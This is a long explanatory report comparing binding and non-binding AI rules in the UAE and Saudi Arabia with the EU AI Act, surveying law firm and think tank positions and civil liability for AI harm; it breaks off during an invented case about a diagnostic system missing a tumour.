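# Law firms and policy analysts on binding AI laws for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

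## What rules govern AI in the UAE and Saudi Arabia now, and how do they differ from the EU AI Act?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are the two largest economies in the Gulf, and both governments back artificial intelligence (AI) heavily. Neither has a binding law that deals specifically with AI and applies across sectors. They rely on official statements of principle, data protection law, industry-specific rules, and the ordinary law on contracts, injuries and crime. The European Union, by contrast, adopted a binding, cross-sector AI law in 2024. That law, the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. Law firms and policy analysts who write about the Gulf often compare its rules with the Act, but they disagree on whether the Gulf should have a similar law.

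### Soft law, sector rules and AI statutes

Soft law consists of principles, charters and guidelines that state expected conduct but carry no legal penalty of their own. The UAE's June 2024 Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence is an example, so a company that ignores it does not in itself break the law.

Ras Al Khaimah, one of the UAE's seven emirates, has a new law regulating autonomous vehicles, which Thomson Reuters' *Key Legal Updates in the UAE* lists among the changes of early 2026. The law is binding, but it applies only to that sector and not to others such as banking or health care.

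The closest Gulf example of an AI statute is a Bahraini bill. In December 2024, Muneera Al-Khalifa called it the region's first comprehensive AI law in the US Law Library of Congress's *FALQs* series, but the article does not report that the bill was enacted. The Shura Council, Bahrain's upper house, approved a text of 38 articles in April 2024, and the bill then went to the government for formal drafting. It would require a licence to develop or sell AI systems, forbid decisions about human life or liberty that rest on AI alone, and let injured people claim compensation from developers.

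### The UAE

The Charter's twelve principles cover ties between people and machines, safety, algorithmic bias, data privacy, transparency, human oversight, governance and accountability, technological excellence, commitment to human values, peaceful coexistence with AI, public awareness, and compliance with treaties and existing law. Only the last refers to rules a court could enforce, and those rules already apply without the Charter.

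Federal Decree-Law No. 25 of 2018, on "projects of a future nature", is binding and mentions AI, but its purpose is to allow new technology. Al-Khalifa explains that where no legislation covers an innovative project, the Cabinet may grant an interim licence, set conditions, and temporarily exempt the project from any federal law that would block it. Managing IP's *AI regulation in the UAE* quotes the licensing power, which extends to any innovative project "using artificial intelligence". The conditions could be strict, but they bind only the licence holder, and a company whose product already fits within existing law has no reason to apply.

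The main federal law that constrains AI developers, who build systems, and deployers, who use them in their own work, is therefore the Personal Data Protection Law (the UAE PDPL), Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021. It governs the personal data that goes into AI systems and gives people a right to object to automated decisions that seriously affect them. But it excludes large categories of data: government data, and health, banking and credit data that other legislation protects. Medical diagnosis and credit scoring are two standard examples of high-risk uses of AI, where errors can seriously harm people's safety or rights, so sector laws govern much of that activity.

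The UAE PDPL came into force in January 2022, but by June 2026 the government had still not issued the regulations needed to implement it. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) reports that no authority had a clear mandate to supervise the private sector. The UAE Data Office, where people were supposed to bring complaints, never became fully operational. Once the regulations are issued, businesses will have six months to comply, according to *Technology and Data*, a review of the region by the law firm CMS from the start of 2026.

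The UAE's two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), have their own regulators and their own civil and commercial law, which International Tax Review's *UAE Civil Transactions Law 2025* traces to a federal statute of 2004. Federal criminal law still applies inside them. Varghese (2026) reported in *UAE issues financial free zone law to expand mainland access* that a federal decree-law in November 2026 gave financial firms more scope to work across the boundary between the zones and the mainland, but kept the two legal and supervisory frameworks separate.

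The DIFC has what is probably the closest thing to a binding, general AI rule in either country. Regulation 10 of its Data Protection Regulations applies to any machine-based system "operating in an autonomous or semi-autonomous manner" that processes personal data and generates output from it. White & Case, an international law firm, set out the main duties in a 2024 guide:

- Deployers and operators must give users clear notice that a system uses AI, with a description of its purposes and principles.
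- They must ensure that the system's design complies with a binding set of principles.

The DIFC's data protection law separately defines "high risk processing", which can include AI that materially increases the risk to a person's security or rights. A person who suffers damage from a breach can seek compensation in the DIFC's courts. These rules apply only to the processing of personal data with a connection to the zone. Regulation 10 would not cover a faulty AI controller in a DIFC building's lifts unless it also processed someone's data. ADGM had no equivalent regulation when White & Case wrote. CMS expected the DIFC to start enforcing Regulation 10 more actively during 2026.

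#### The federal AI and data authority

On 14 June 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority that reports directly to the Cabinet. It takes over the work of the federal AI office, the Data Office and the digital government arm of the telecommunications regulator. Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, chairs it.

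Based on its published description, the UAE's AI and Data Authority can propose legislation but cannot make it. The official statement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, lists "proposing national public policies, legislation and strategies" among the authority's functions. Ata (2026), in *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*, wrote of "developing" legislation, but the official wording is more reliable. The authority can set standards and guidelines itself, but its stated task of ensuring compliance extends "across federal entities", which are government bodies. The announcement mentions no power to license, inspect or fine private companies.

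Lawyers have read the gap differently. Morgan Lewis reports that the market expects the authority to finish the UAE PDPL's regulations and start enforcing the law, and thinks the structure for doing so is now in place for the first time. Al Tamimi & Company is more cautious in *UAE Establishes New Federal Authority for AI and Data*, where it says the authority's practical influence will depend on whether its formal mandate includes rulemaking, supervision or enforcement, and on how it works with the emirates, the sector regulators and the free zones. The firm lists a comprehensive AI law as one possible next step, alongside sector regulations, guidance, voluntary or mandatory standards, and a mix of these. Earlier in the year, CMS wrote that a general regulation of AI "seems unlikely".

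### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has had a central AI body, the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), since 2019. SDAIA issues the kingdom's nonbinding AI guidance and also enforces its binding data protection law.

SDAIA's AI ethics principles of September 2023 cover fairness, privacy and security, humanity, social and environmental benefit, reliability and safety, transparency, and accountability. They also sort AI systems into risk levels, from little or none to unacceptable, much like the EU AI Act. According to Al-Khalifa, SDAIA can measure how well organisations comply with the principles and can audit them, but the principles set no penalty for failing an audit.

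In January 2024 SDAIA added two guidelines on generative AI. The version for government sets out which data officials may put into such tools and requires human review of the output. The version for the public covers everyone who designs, deploys or uses generative AI in the kingdom. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* classes SDAIA's guidance as non-binding unless an enforceable law, such as the data protection law, backs it. But in its 2026 review CMS expected the guidelines to become the "de facto benchmark" in supervisory reviews, audits and investigations. That seems plausible, because an investigator deciding whether a company handled data responsibly will naturally turn to the regulator's own checklist. SDAIA has since launched a National AI Risk Management Framework, which Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) describes as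 a national reference for public and private bodies. A draft Responsible AI Policy dates from April 2026.

The binding element is the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law (the Saudi PDPL). Fines can reach SAR 5 million (about $1.3 million), and the authorities may double them for repeat violations. Intentional, harmful disclosure of sensitive data is a crime, and people harmed by a violation can ask a court for compensation. CMS reports that 2025 was the law's first full year of enforcement and that SDAIA activated complaints committees but issued no high-profile fines. So the Saudi law, unlike the UAE's federal one, has a working supervisor. Because the law governs data, it applies if a lender's model misuses an applicant's records, but not if an AI system on a building site drops a load because it misjudged the wind.

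Despite its title, Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law sets no safety duties for AI systems or models. The Communications, Space and Technology Commission, the telecommunications regulator, published the draft for consultation in April 2025. It would create "data embassies", facilities in the kingdom where foreign states or companies could keep data under their own country's law. The draft offers three types of hub (private, extended and virtual) with differing degrees of foreign control. CMS notes that the kingdom has not enacted it.

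### The EU AI Act

Al Tamimi & Company contrasts the UAE's reliance on general laws, such as the penal code and the cybercrime law, with the EU's "comprehensive risk-based legislative framework". Under the EU framework, a company's duties depend on what its AI system is used for.

The EU AI Act bans some practices whatever safeguards a company adds. These include manipulation that causes significant harm, social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, emotion recognition at work or in schools (except for medical or safety reasons), and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places.

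**High-risk uses.** A system is high-risk if it forms part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices or lifts, or if it is used for a listed purpose, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, essential public services, policing, migration or the courts. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, unless they profile people. The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and complete a conformity assessment before sale. The deployer must follow the instructions, keep the system's logs and assign competent people to oversee it. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights.

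**Transparency duties.** People must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless that is obvious. Developers must mark synthetic content so that machines can detect it, and deployers must disclose deepfakes.

**General-purpose AI models** can perform many different tasks and go into many products. The EU AI Act requires their developers to document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them adversarially, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, will normally pass that threshold.

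Under the EU AI Act, the maximum fine for a prohibited use of AI is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most other breaches, including those by developers of general-purpose models, carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%. For small companies, the limit is generally the lower of the two figures.

The Act gives individuals few rights. Anyone can complain to a national market surveillance authority, and people significantly affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system can ask the deployer for an explanation. The Act itself gives no right to damages.

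#### Reach over Gulf firms

The Act applies to developers anywhere who put a system or general-purpose model on the EU market, and to developers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used there. A Dubai company that sells CV-ranking software to an employer in Munich is a provider of a high-risk system. A Riyadh firm that scores loan applicants for a bank in Madrid falls within the Act even if its software never leaves Saudi Arabia. An Abu Dhabi laboratory that offers a general-purpose model in Europe must meet the Act's requirements for such models. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there if they provide high-risk systems or general-purpose models, though some open-source models are exempt. The Act does not cover a Dubai bank that scores its customers in Dubai for its own lending, even if some are European citizens.

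#### The timetable

The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to give companies more time on high-risk uses. The dates now run as follows:

- 2 February 2025: the original prohibitions took effect.
- 2 August 2025: duties for new general-purpose models began. Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027.
- 2 August 2026: most transparency duties began, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models.
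- 2 December 2026: the duty to mark synthetic content reached generative systems that were on the market before August, and a new ban took effect on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.
- 2 December 2027: duties begin for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring.
- 2 August 2028: duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products.

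Because of the delay, a bank in Frankfurt does not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk duties for credit scoring in December 2026. But it knows what those duties will be and when they start, whereas a bank in Riyadh or on the UAE mainland does not know what a general AI law would require or when it would apply.

### Where the three stand in December 2026

Neither Gulf country has enacted an AI statute. For the UAE, CMS's *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates* found no dedicated AI law in force, and Al Tamimi & Company confirmed this after the June announcement. There is less evidence since then, but a 1 October column in the newspaper Al Bayan, *الإمارات تكتب قانون المستقبل* ("The UAE writes the law of the future", 2026), also treats AI legislation as something the country has yet to build. The "statute" with AI in its name that the Saudi cabinet approved in August 2026 governs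 a UNESCO-sponsored research centre in Riyadh and does not regulate AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026).

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding force** | Soft law on AI; binding data protection law, DIFC Regulation 10 and some sector rules | Soft law on AI; binding Saudi PDPL and some sector rules | Binding AI statute; high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
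| **Regulator** | Federal AI and data authority, with unclear powers over private firms; separate DIFC and ADGM data commissioners | SDAIA, alongside sector regulators | National authorities; the Commission for general-purpose models |
| **Penalties** | No general AI penalties; sanctions under DIFC and ADGM data law | No general AI penalties; up to SAR 5 million under the Saudi PDPL, double for repeats | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
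| **Individual redress** | Federal data complaints barely workable; compensation claims under DIFC data law | Complaints to SDAIA and compensation claims under the Saudi PDPL | Complaints, and explanations of some high-risk decisions; no damages under the Act itself |

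## Who is asking for binding AI rules, and who is not?

Few people who write about AI law in the Gulf ask for an AI statute. Law firms mostly describe the existing rules and tell clients how to work within them, and the two firms that have stated a preference lean towards lighter regulation. Demands for binding rules come mainly from think tanks and academics, most of whom want specific duties, such as transparency, to become enforceable but leave open whether one general law should impose them.

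### The law firms

Al Tamimi & Company's *Artificial Intelligence*, from March 2020, states the clearest preference, which is that industry-specific rules "appear to be more appropriate" than a broad law. The firm gave the Abu Dhabi health department's policy on AI in health care as an example. It reasoned that a sector regulator can deal quickly with a specific risk, while a law covering every industry brings unintended consequences. Existing law could serve as "a good foundation" in the meantime.

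Parts of that argument are now outdated. The firm endorsed existing law only for "the level of AI that is generally available today", more than two years before ChatGPT was released. It also cited a European Commission white paper as support for amending existing laws, but the Commission proposed the EU AI Act the following year. The firm's concern about unintended consequences does not depend on either point.

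The firm's later articles neither repeat the preference nor withdraw it. Al Tamimi & Company's *When AI Goes Wrong* (2025) notes that comprehensive AI-specific liability frameworks "have yet to emerge" in the Gulf, and advises clients to document human oversight and secure audit rights from vendors. *What's Ahead For Digital And Data Regulation Across MENA* (2026), published a month later, recommends putting into contracts much of what a statute might require: accuracy thresholds, correction of bias, control over model updates and a right to leave. Such a contract protects a bank that buys a credit-scoring model, but an applicant whom the model turns down is not a party to it.

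After the UAE announced its federal AI authority in June 2026, Al Tamimi & Company listed a comprehensive AI law among several options but did not recommend any of them. The firm's forecast has changed more than its advice. In 2020 it expected more industry-specific rules, and by 2026 it was telling clients to prepare for "a more active and structured regulatory environment", whatever form that takes.

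The other firm with a stated preference, Clyde & Co, wrote about a narrow subject, the use of AI in private dispute resolution. Its *AI and Arbitration* (2025) counts "a light-touch approach to AI regulation which emphasizes self-regulation" among the UAE's advantages. The UAE's Federal Arbitration Law requires an arbitrator to be a "natural person", which rules out an AI arbitrator on the mainland without mentioning AI. The DIFC and ADGM laws have no such wording, though Clyde & Co thinks they also assume a human. The firm still sees a role for legislation where software would decide people's legal rights. It expects serious complications if anyone challenges an award made by AI, "until there is a clear protocol or legislative backing in place".

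Two Bird & Bird lawyers, O'Connell and Christie, came closer to a general demand in 2025, when they wrote in *GCC* that the spread of AI "arguably" brings "a need for regulatory frameworks". But the claim is hedged, a framework need not be a statute, and the rest of the article describes what each Gulf state has done and offers the firm's help. They also identify Qatar as the only country in the region with legally binding AI guidelines, which apply to financial firms licensed by its central bank.

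Charles Russell Speechlys' *A Closer Look at the Current State of Artificial Intelligence Regulation* predicts that SDAIA and other Saudi regulators will issue binding AI rules "in the next few years", but the firm did not say that the kingdom should legislate. It thought the Gulf might go "its own way". The firm wrote this after September 2023, while the EU's rules were still a proposal. As of December 2026, SDAIA's AI guidance remains non-binding.

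A statement that no AI law exists is even weaker evidence of support for binding rules. Three law firms' descriptions of the UAE's position contain no request for change. On its UAE page, CMS answers "Not at present" when asked whether AI legislation is forthcoming. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also found no AI-specific legislation in the UAE, and observed that AI "continues to stretch existing legal frameworks". In November 2024, Ashurst's *UAE* described the government's aim as "a flexible regulatory regime" that encourages good practice and foreign investment.

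Law firms sell compliance advice, so they have a financial interest in AI regulation, but it is hard to say whether binding rules would serve that interest. A Gulf version of the EU AI Act would bring them years of work, but the present uncertainty also brings them work. The purpose of their articles probably explains their position on binding rules better. Lawyers write the articles for companies that must act under today's law, and a firm with government clients has little to gain from telling a government that its laws are inadequate.

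### Think tanks and academics

The most detailed case for enforceable duties comes from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Its May 2026 paper, *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026), assesses the UAE on five "pillars": strategic vision, governance capacity, human capital, innovation ecosystem and industrial capacity. It scores three metrics in each pillar from 1 to 5, using international indices and qualitative evidence such as policy records, then adds up the five pillar averages. The UAE's total was 17.5 out of 25, which makes it an "advanced AI power".

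That total measures a country's capacity for AI and is a poor guide to how well its law protects people. Governance supplies at most 5 of the 25 points. A country with the lowest possible governance score, 1, would still reach 17.5 if its other four pillars averaged just over 4. Ray and colleagues call the UAE's governance score "mid-range", but they found that the country's ethical guidelines, including the 2024 Charter, "lack enforcement mechanisms, limiting their practical reach". They also wrote that the government's ability to move quickly reduces opportunities for public debate and independent oversight.

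Their remedy includes "enforceable algorithmic transparency standards, consumer-facing protections, and independent regulatory oversight". But they say only that "opportunities remain to strengthen" these measures, and the formal recommendation that follows asks only for channels of consultation with industry and civil society. Their clearest request for binding rules concerns data centres, for which they recommend a single licensing framework with "mandated benchmarks" for water and power use.

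The Atlantic Council discloses that Google supported the study. The UAE's embassy supports the wider work of the GeoTech Center, which produced the study, though the centre describes that work as independent of it. Neither sponsor has an obvious interest in publicising weak enforcement, which makes the study's finding on that point more credible. The sponsorship could have softened the recommendations, but the text does not show whether it did.

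A broader academic study reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025), in *AI Governance in the GCC States*, analysed the national AI strategies of the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), along with related laws and policies. They coded the documents by theme, and agreement between coders was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

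Albous and colleagues call the pattern they found "soft regulation". Gulf governments issued four AI governance documents in 2024 but added only one AI provision to their laws. All six states took part in non-binding UN and UNESCO agreements on AI, and none joined the Council of Europe's binding treaty. Albous and colleagues warn of "ethicswashing", in which a government or company proclaims high principles without robust enforcement. They recommend stronger "legal mechanisms" but do not ask for a single AI statute, and they suggest that Gulf states may in time borrow risk-management features from the EU.

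The authors acknowledge that documents may not show how officials and companies behave, and that they did not study long-term effects. The study therefore shows that the Gulf relies on soft law, but not that soft law has led to more harm than binding rules would have. The findings also depend on which documents were counted. In their count, the Saudi strategy does not mention robustness and safety, although SDAIA's separate ethics principles cover reliability and safety. They also treat the UAE PDPL as "a crucial indicator of the government's commitment" to including others in AI policy, although the government had not issued the regulations needed to apply it. One of the three authors works at the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai, and a Kuwaiti science foundation supported the research.

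#### Binding rules for investors

Soliman (2025), writing for the Middle East Institute, another Washington think tank, is mainly concerned with commerce. *From Crude to Compute* argues that the six Gulf states should build a shared network of data centres and AI services aligned with American technology. Soliman wants them to "agree on a single digital framework" because their differing laws on cross-border data transfers will drive AI companies away. He also wants every Gulf state to have its own regulatory sandbox, a scheme for trying out products under a regulator's supervision, and a testing regime to support the last step before an AI product's release. Harmonised data law would be binding, but it would be meant to reassure foreign investors. Soliman does not recommend an AI statute to protect the people these systems affect.

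The General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of an American venture capital firm, supported the report. Soliman is also a director at McLarty Associates, where he advises on technology, AI, finance and energy. Those ties fit the report's focus on investment, though the institute says it keeps strict intellectual independence.

Two years earlier he had put more weight on binding rules in general. In *AI global governance regime gradually taking shape*, Soliman (2023) expected the EU AI Act and President Biden's executive order to matter more than Britain's AI Safety Summit because of their "specificity and enforceability". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the Act, though amended, is still law. Statutes are harder to undo than executive orders, which is one reason to prefer them.

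#### Nearest to a statute

In November 2025, the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, published *Trump’s AI thaw*, the most direct case for borrowing from Europe. It recommends that European and Gulf policymakers adopt the EU AI Act's framework as "a shared basis for cooperation". ECFR argues that Gulf governments would gain the trust of foreign partners and a method for sorting AI by risk, and that the Act's protection of sensitive data would suit their concern with cybersecurity.

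The same article gives reasons they might refuse. The Act restricts live biometric surveillance of the public, which Gulf states regard as essential to internal security. Its compliance duties slow down governments that want speed and scale, and its safeguards for rights fit poorly with centralised control. The article offers no argument against these objections, only a "nevertheless". It also proposes a more practical option for European companies that use Gulf computing power. "Data embassies" on Gulf soil, under full European jurisdiction, would protect the Europeans' data without changing Gulf law. ECFR takes no collective positions, so the article is one author's view of how Europe can benefit from cooperation.

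Some people inside the UAE are calling for AI legislation. In the October 2026 column in Al Bayan, Nidal Al Tunaiji urged the country to make it a pillar of its future leadership. The column favours a flexible legal system over rigid rules, but wants it to divide responsibility among those who develop, operate and use AI. In *Custodian of Autonomous AI Systems in the UAE* (2025), Abdou, who teaches private law at the University of Kalba in Sharjah, calls a legal framework for AI "of great importance" because the prospect of irreparable harm creates legal insecurity. Neither author specifies a single statute on the EU model, but both treat new law as necessary, which the law firms avoid doing.

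### Certainty, flexibility and cost

Both camps cite investment to support their position. Ray and colleagues argue that more consistent rules would reduce uncertainty for companies and strengthen the UAE's credibility. According to Ashurst's description of its policy, the government hopes that flexibility will attract foreign capital. The largest deals support the case for flexibility. ECFR lists Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the Abu Dhabi company G42 and the planned one-gigawatt "Stargate UAE" project with OpenAI, neither of which had to wait for an AI statute. But companies of that size can negotiate their own protections with state-backed partners, while a small firm buying recruitment software cannot. None of these authors measures whether legal uncertainty keeps such small firms away.

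The case for binding law is stronger on enforceability. A statute would add the penalties that soft law lacks, but it would not guarantee a working regulator, as the long wait for the UAE PDPL's regulations shows. Anyone who wants binding AI rules in the UAE has to explain why a new law would fare better. Saudi Arabia is better placed because SDAIA already enforces the Saudi PDPL.

Compliance would cost some organizations more than others. A Dubai company that sells high-risk systems in Europe will have to meet the EU AI Act anyway, so a similar law at home would add fairly little to its costs. A clinic in Sharjah that uses a diagnostic tool for local patients would face a new expense. That supports writing rules sector by sector, since a health regulator can judge what a clinic needs to do.

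Sector rules work less well for uses that have no obvious sector regulator, such as hiring. Al Tamimi & Company pointed out in 2020 that anti-discrimination law already covers recruitment software biased against women. But that law punishes discrimination without requiring anyone to test the software first. The EU AI Act will require developers to manage such risks before sale. This gap is the best argument for a cross-sector law, though it supports a short law covering what falls between regulators as much as it supports a copy of the Act.

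### Laws that AI helps to update

The usual objection to an AI statute is that the technology will outrun it. The UAE has a plan that could weaken this objection. On 14 April 2025 the Cabinet approved a "Regulatory Intelligence" system and an office to run it, as BSA Law's *Smart Legislation With Human Oversight* (2025) recounts. The government presented a white paper on the idea at Davos in January 2026, and Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* explains how it would work:

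1. The government would gather federal, emirate and free-zone legislation and case law into a machine-readable "digital twin" of the legal system.
2. Software would search it for gaps, conflicts and redundancies.
3. AI would help to draft new provisions within limits that people set, and people would review the drafts.
4. The system would track the effects of each law against defined measures, and officials could respond with guidance or small amendments.

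If this works, the government could pass a binding AI law and adjust it as models change, so the need for flexibility would be a weaker reason to stay with soft law. But businesses would have less certainty. Marie Chowdhry, a Dubai-based lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects "faster, more data-driven regulatory shifts" and closer, real-time oversight. A company that designs a product to meet one version of a rule might find another in force at launch. The white paper puts coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law", but that does not give businesses a fixed date of application. Notice periods and a ban on retrospective amendments would help.

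Boodle Hatfield's *AI & Lawmaking in the UAE* warns that hallucinations in AI-drafted laws, plausible statements that a model has made up, could damage the rule of law. The firm finds some reassurance in the Supreme Federal Court's power to strike down unconstitutional laws. That protection is limited because a law with a wrong cross-reference or a badly drawn definition can still be constitutional. Human review before enactment matters more. The white paper provides for this review and, according to Chowdhry, keeps an authorised person in command at every critical point.

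### Would a statute restrain the state?

Most of these arguments rest on the assumption that the danger comes from private companies and that the government will police them, but in the Gulf the state is also a leading developer and user of AI. Toukan (2025), in *The Gulf’s AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism*, points to the region's record of using technology for surveillance and cross-border repression. She fears that safeguards "may be deprioritized, feigned, or co-opted" because governments lead most AI development there and the United States applies little pressure for responsible use. She calls for "a closer look" at whether the risks require stricter regulation than general guidance, but does not ask for a statute.

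Her worry applies to binding law as well as soft law. The UAE PDPL excludes government data, and an AI statute could do the same. The UAE's new AI authority answers to the Cabinet, and SDAIA both supervises data protection and builds AI for the Saudi government. Its Estishraf system uses government data to support official decisions, according to Albous and colleagues. If such bodies enforced an AI statute, they could discipline a careless bank but leave police facial recognition alone. If the statute required licences, as the Bahraini bill would, officials could also gain more control over who may build AI.

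Soft law restrains the state even less, so none of this is a reason to prefer it. But a law's contents matter more than whether it is called an AI statute. To protect people from government AI systems, a law would have to expressly cover public bodies and let a court or regulator outside the Cabinet's control examine those systems. The independent oversight that Ray and colleagues recommend would be a larger concession for either government than imposing duties on private companies.

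## Does existing law leave people harmed by AI without a remedy?

Existing law offers a partial remedy. A person harmed by an AI system in the UAE or Saudi Arabia can sue under the country's civil code, which covers harmful acts in general, whether or not they involve AI. The claim is fairly strong if a doctor, a bank employee or someone else made an identifiable mistake, but much weaker if everyone in the country acted reasonably and the error came from software that a foreign company built.

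Courts have given almost no guidance so far. In December 2025, Al Tamimi & Company knew of no public lawsuit that had tested the DIFC's rules on autonomous systems. The one Gulf penalty it reported was a Saudi fine of SAR 9,000 (about $2,400) for altering another person's photograph with AI and using the result commercially without permission. That was a copyright case, so it does not help establish who pays when an AI system makes a mistake.

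### What a claimant has to prove

Much of the writing on AI liability in the UAE cites the 1985 civil code, which is no longer in force. The new Civil Transactions Law repealed it from 1 June 2026, according to the official text, UAE Legislation's *مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لسنة 2025 بإصدار قانون المعاملات المدنية* (2025). The new law is not retroactive, so the old code should still govern harmful acts before that date.

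Article 246 of the United Arab Emirates' new code, *Federal Decree by Law No. (25) of 2025* (2025), requires anyone whose act harms another person to compensate them. The claimant has to show an act, a harm and a causal link. The article does not mention fault, but Article 247 adds conditions for indirect harm. In the English version, a person who causes harm directly must pay "without any condition", while a person who causes it indirectly must pay only if they were a "transgressor", they acted intentionally, or "the act led to the harm".

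That last alternative is loose enough that a court could award compensation without finding carelessness. But Abouhaiba, Khouli and Khater (2026), in *Towards Protecting the Injured Party from Errors and Hallucinations of Artificial Intelligence*, still treat fault as something the claimant must prove. They expect fault and causation to be hard to prove when nobody can reconstruct how a system reached its output.

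Under the UAE's 1985 civil code, a judge could choose whether to hold an employer liable for an employee's harmful act. ATB Legal's *New UAE Civil Code* (2026) points out that this liability is now mandatory if the employee acted in the course of their duties or because of them.

Under Article 120 of Saudi Arabia's *Civil Transactions Law* (Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers, 2023), a person whose fault harms someone else must compensate them, so the claimant has to show fault. But once the claimant has attributed a harmful act to the defendant, Article 121 presumes that the act caused the harm unless the defendant proves otherwise.

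In both countries, a defendant can avoid liability by proving that the harm had a cause beyond their control, such as the act of a third party. Special laws on liability also take precedence over both codes, so legislation on medical practice or product safety could change the result in a particular case.

In theory, UAE consumer law offers another remedy. According to University of York guidance that predates the new code, the law imposes strict liability (liability without proof of negligence) on everyone who helps to circulate a defective product, including manufacturers and suppliers. In practice, consumers had used it to get products repaired, replaced or refunded, while injured people still sued under the civil code.

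### Contracts do not protect strangers

In January 2026, Al Tamimi forecast that general private law, data protection law and sector rules would govern AI in the region that year, "augmented by contractual controls". Alongside its terms on accuracy, bias and updates, the firm recommended clauses on:

- rights in the training data;

- escrow, under which a third party holds a copy of the model in case the vendor fails;
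- indemnities, by which one company promises to cover another's losses.

These clauses decide which company bears a loss. An outsider, such as a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot, generally cannot enforce them. The companies cannot use the contract to block the pedestrian's claim either. Article 257 of the UAE code voids any term that excludes or reduces liability for a harmful act, and Article 173 of the Saudi code forbids agreements that exempt a party from such liability.

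A good contract can still help an injured person indirectly. An indemnity from a wealthy developer makes it more likely that a small operator can pay, and audit rights may give the operator records that a court can examine. But the injured person has no say in whether the operator negotiates either.

### Who is the custodian of an AI system?

Article 271 could let UAE claimants win compensation without proving fault. Anyone who controls mechanical machinery, or things that need special care to prevent harm, must pay for the harm those machines or things cause, "except for what cannot be prevented". The article replaced Article 316 of the 1985 code, which had similar wording. Abdou proposes applying this rule to the operators of autonomous AI systems.

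Abdou identifies two obstacles. Older legal scholarship limited "things" to physical objects, and UAE courts have required a custodian to have actual power to use, direct and control the thing. He replies that the code itself never set that limit on "things". He wants courts to accept "legal custody" in place of actual control. The operator would then have a duty to stop the system from harming others, even without physical control of it.

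His reply on software is persuasive. Abouhaiba and colleagues object that AI is more than a thing, though less than a person, but a court does not have to decide what AI is in general. A program that reads medical scans is something a clinic pays for, runs and can switch off. The argument is even stronger in Saudi Arabia because, under Article 19 of the civil code, "any material or non-material thing" can be the subject of financial rights.

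Abdou's idea of legal custody is harder to defend under the new code than under the 1985 code, which was still in force when Abdou wrote. Article 268 of the new code defines the guardian of a thing as whoever exercises "actual control" over it, personally or through someone else, and presumes that this is the owner. A court would have to overcome that wording to adopt Abdou's idea. The Saudi code has much the same test.

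#### Remote updates

It is hard to tell who has actual control of an AI system when its developer can change it overnight from another country. A clinic that uses AI to analyse scans chooses which patients the system examines and whether to follow its advice, but the developer decides how the system analyses a scan and can make it better or worse without the clinic's involvement.

The presumption about ownership points to different parties depending on what counts as the "thing". The clinic probably owns a scanner with software inside. But if the "thing" is the software alone, the presumption points to the developer, who has usually kept ownership and sold only a licence.

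A sensible court could ask who controlled the particular risk. The developer would be liable for an error that its update introduced, and the clinic would be liable for using on children a system designed for adults. But an injured patient will rarely know, when filing the claim, which kind of error occurred.

Another weakness of Abdou's version of the rule is that it lets the operator escape liability by proving an external cause, which for Abdou includes manufacturing defects and programming errors. After a bad update, the clinic could avoid liability by showing that the developer had made a mistake, and the patient would have to pursue the developer abroad. The rule would then fail in many of the cases Abdou wants it to cover. It would work better if courts treated a defect inside the system as part of the risk that the operator takes on. The operator could then recover the money from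 the developer under their contract.

Abdou recognises that some victims would go unpaid, so he adds compulsory insurance, a compulsory register that identifies each system's operator, and a government guarantee fund that operators would finance. The fund would pay even when the operator had proved an external cause. It would also make the patient's compensation depend less on who counts as custodian.

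### An invented case: the missed tumour

In an invented case, a patient has a chest scan in July 2026 at a private clinic in Dubai, outside the financial free zones. The clinic uses a diagnostic system that it bought through a Dubai supplier from a Canadian developer. Two weeks before the scan, the developer sent out an update that made the system worse at finding small tumours. The system marks the scan as clear, and the doctor agrees. In November a hospital finds a tumour that has spread.

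#### In Dubai

The patient first has to prove what harm the delay caused her. The clinic did not cause the tumour, so medical experts would have to show that treatment in July would have given her a better result.

If a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour without AI, the patient has an ordinary malpractice claim against the doctor, and the use of AI hardly matters. If the tumour was too faint for most radiologists to see, the doctor can argue that it was reasonable to rely on a system with a good record.

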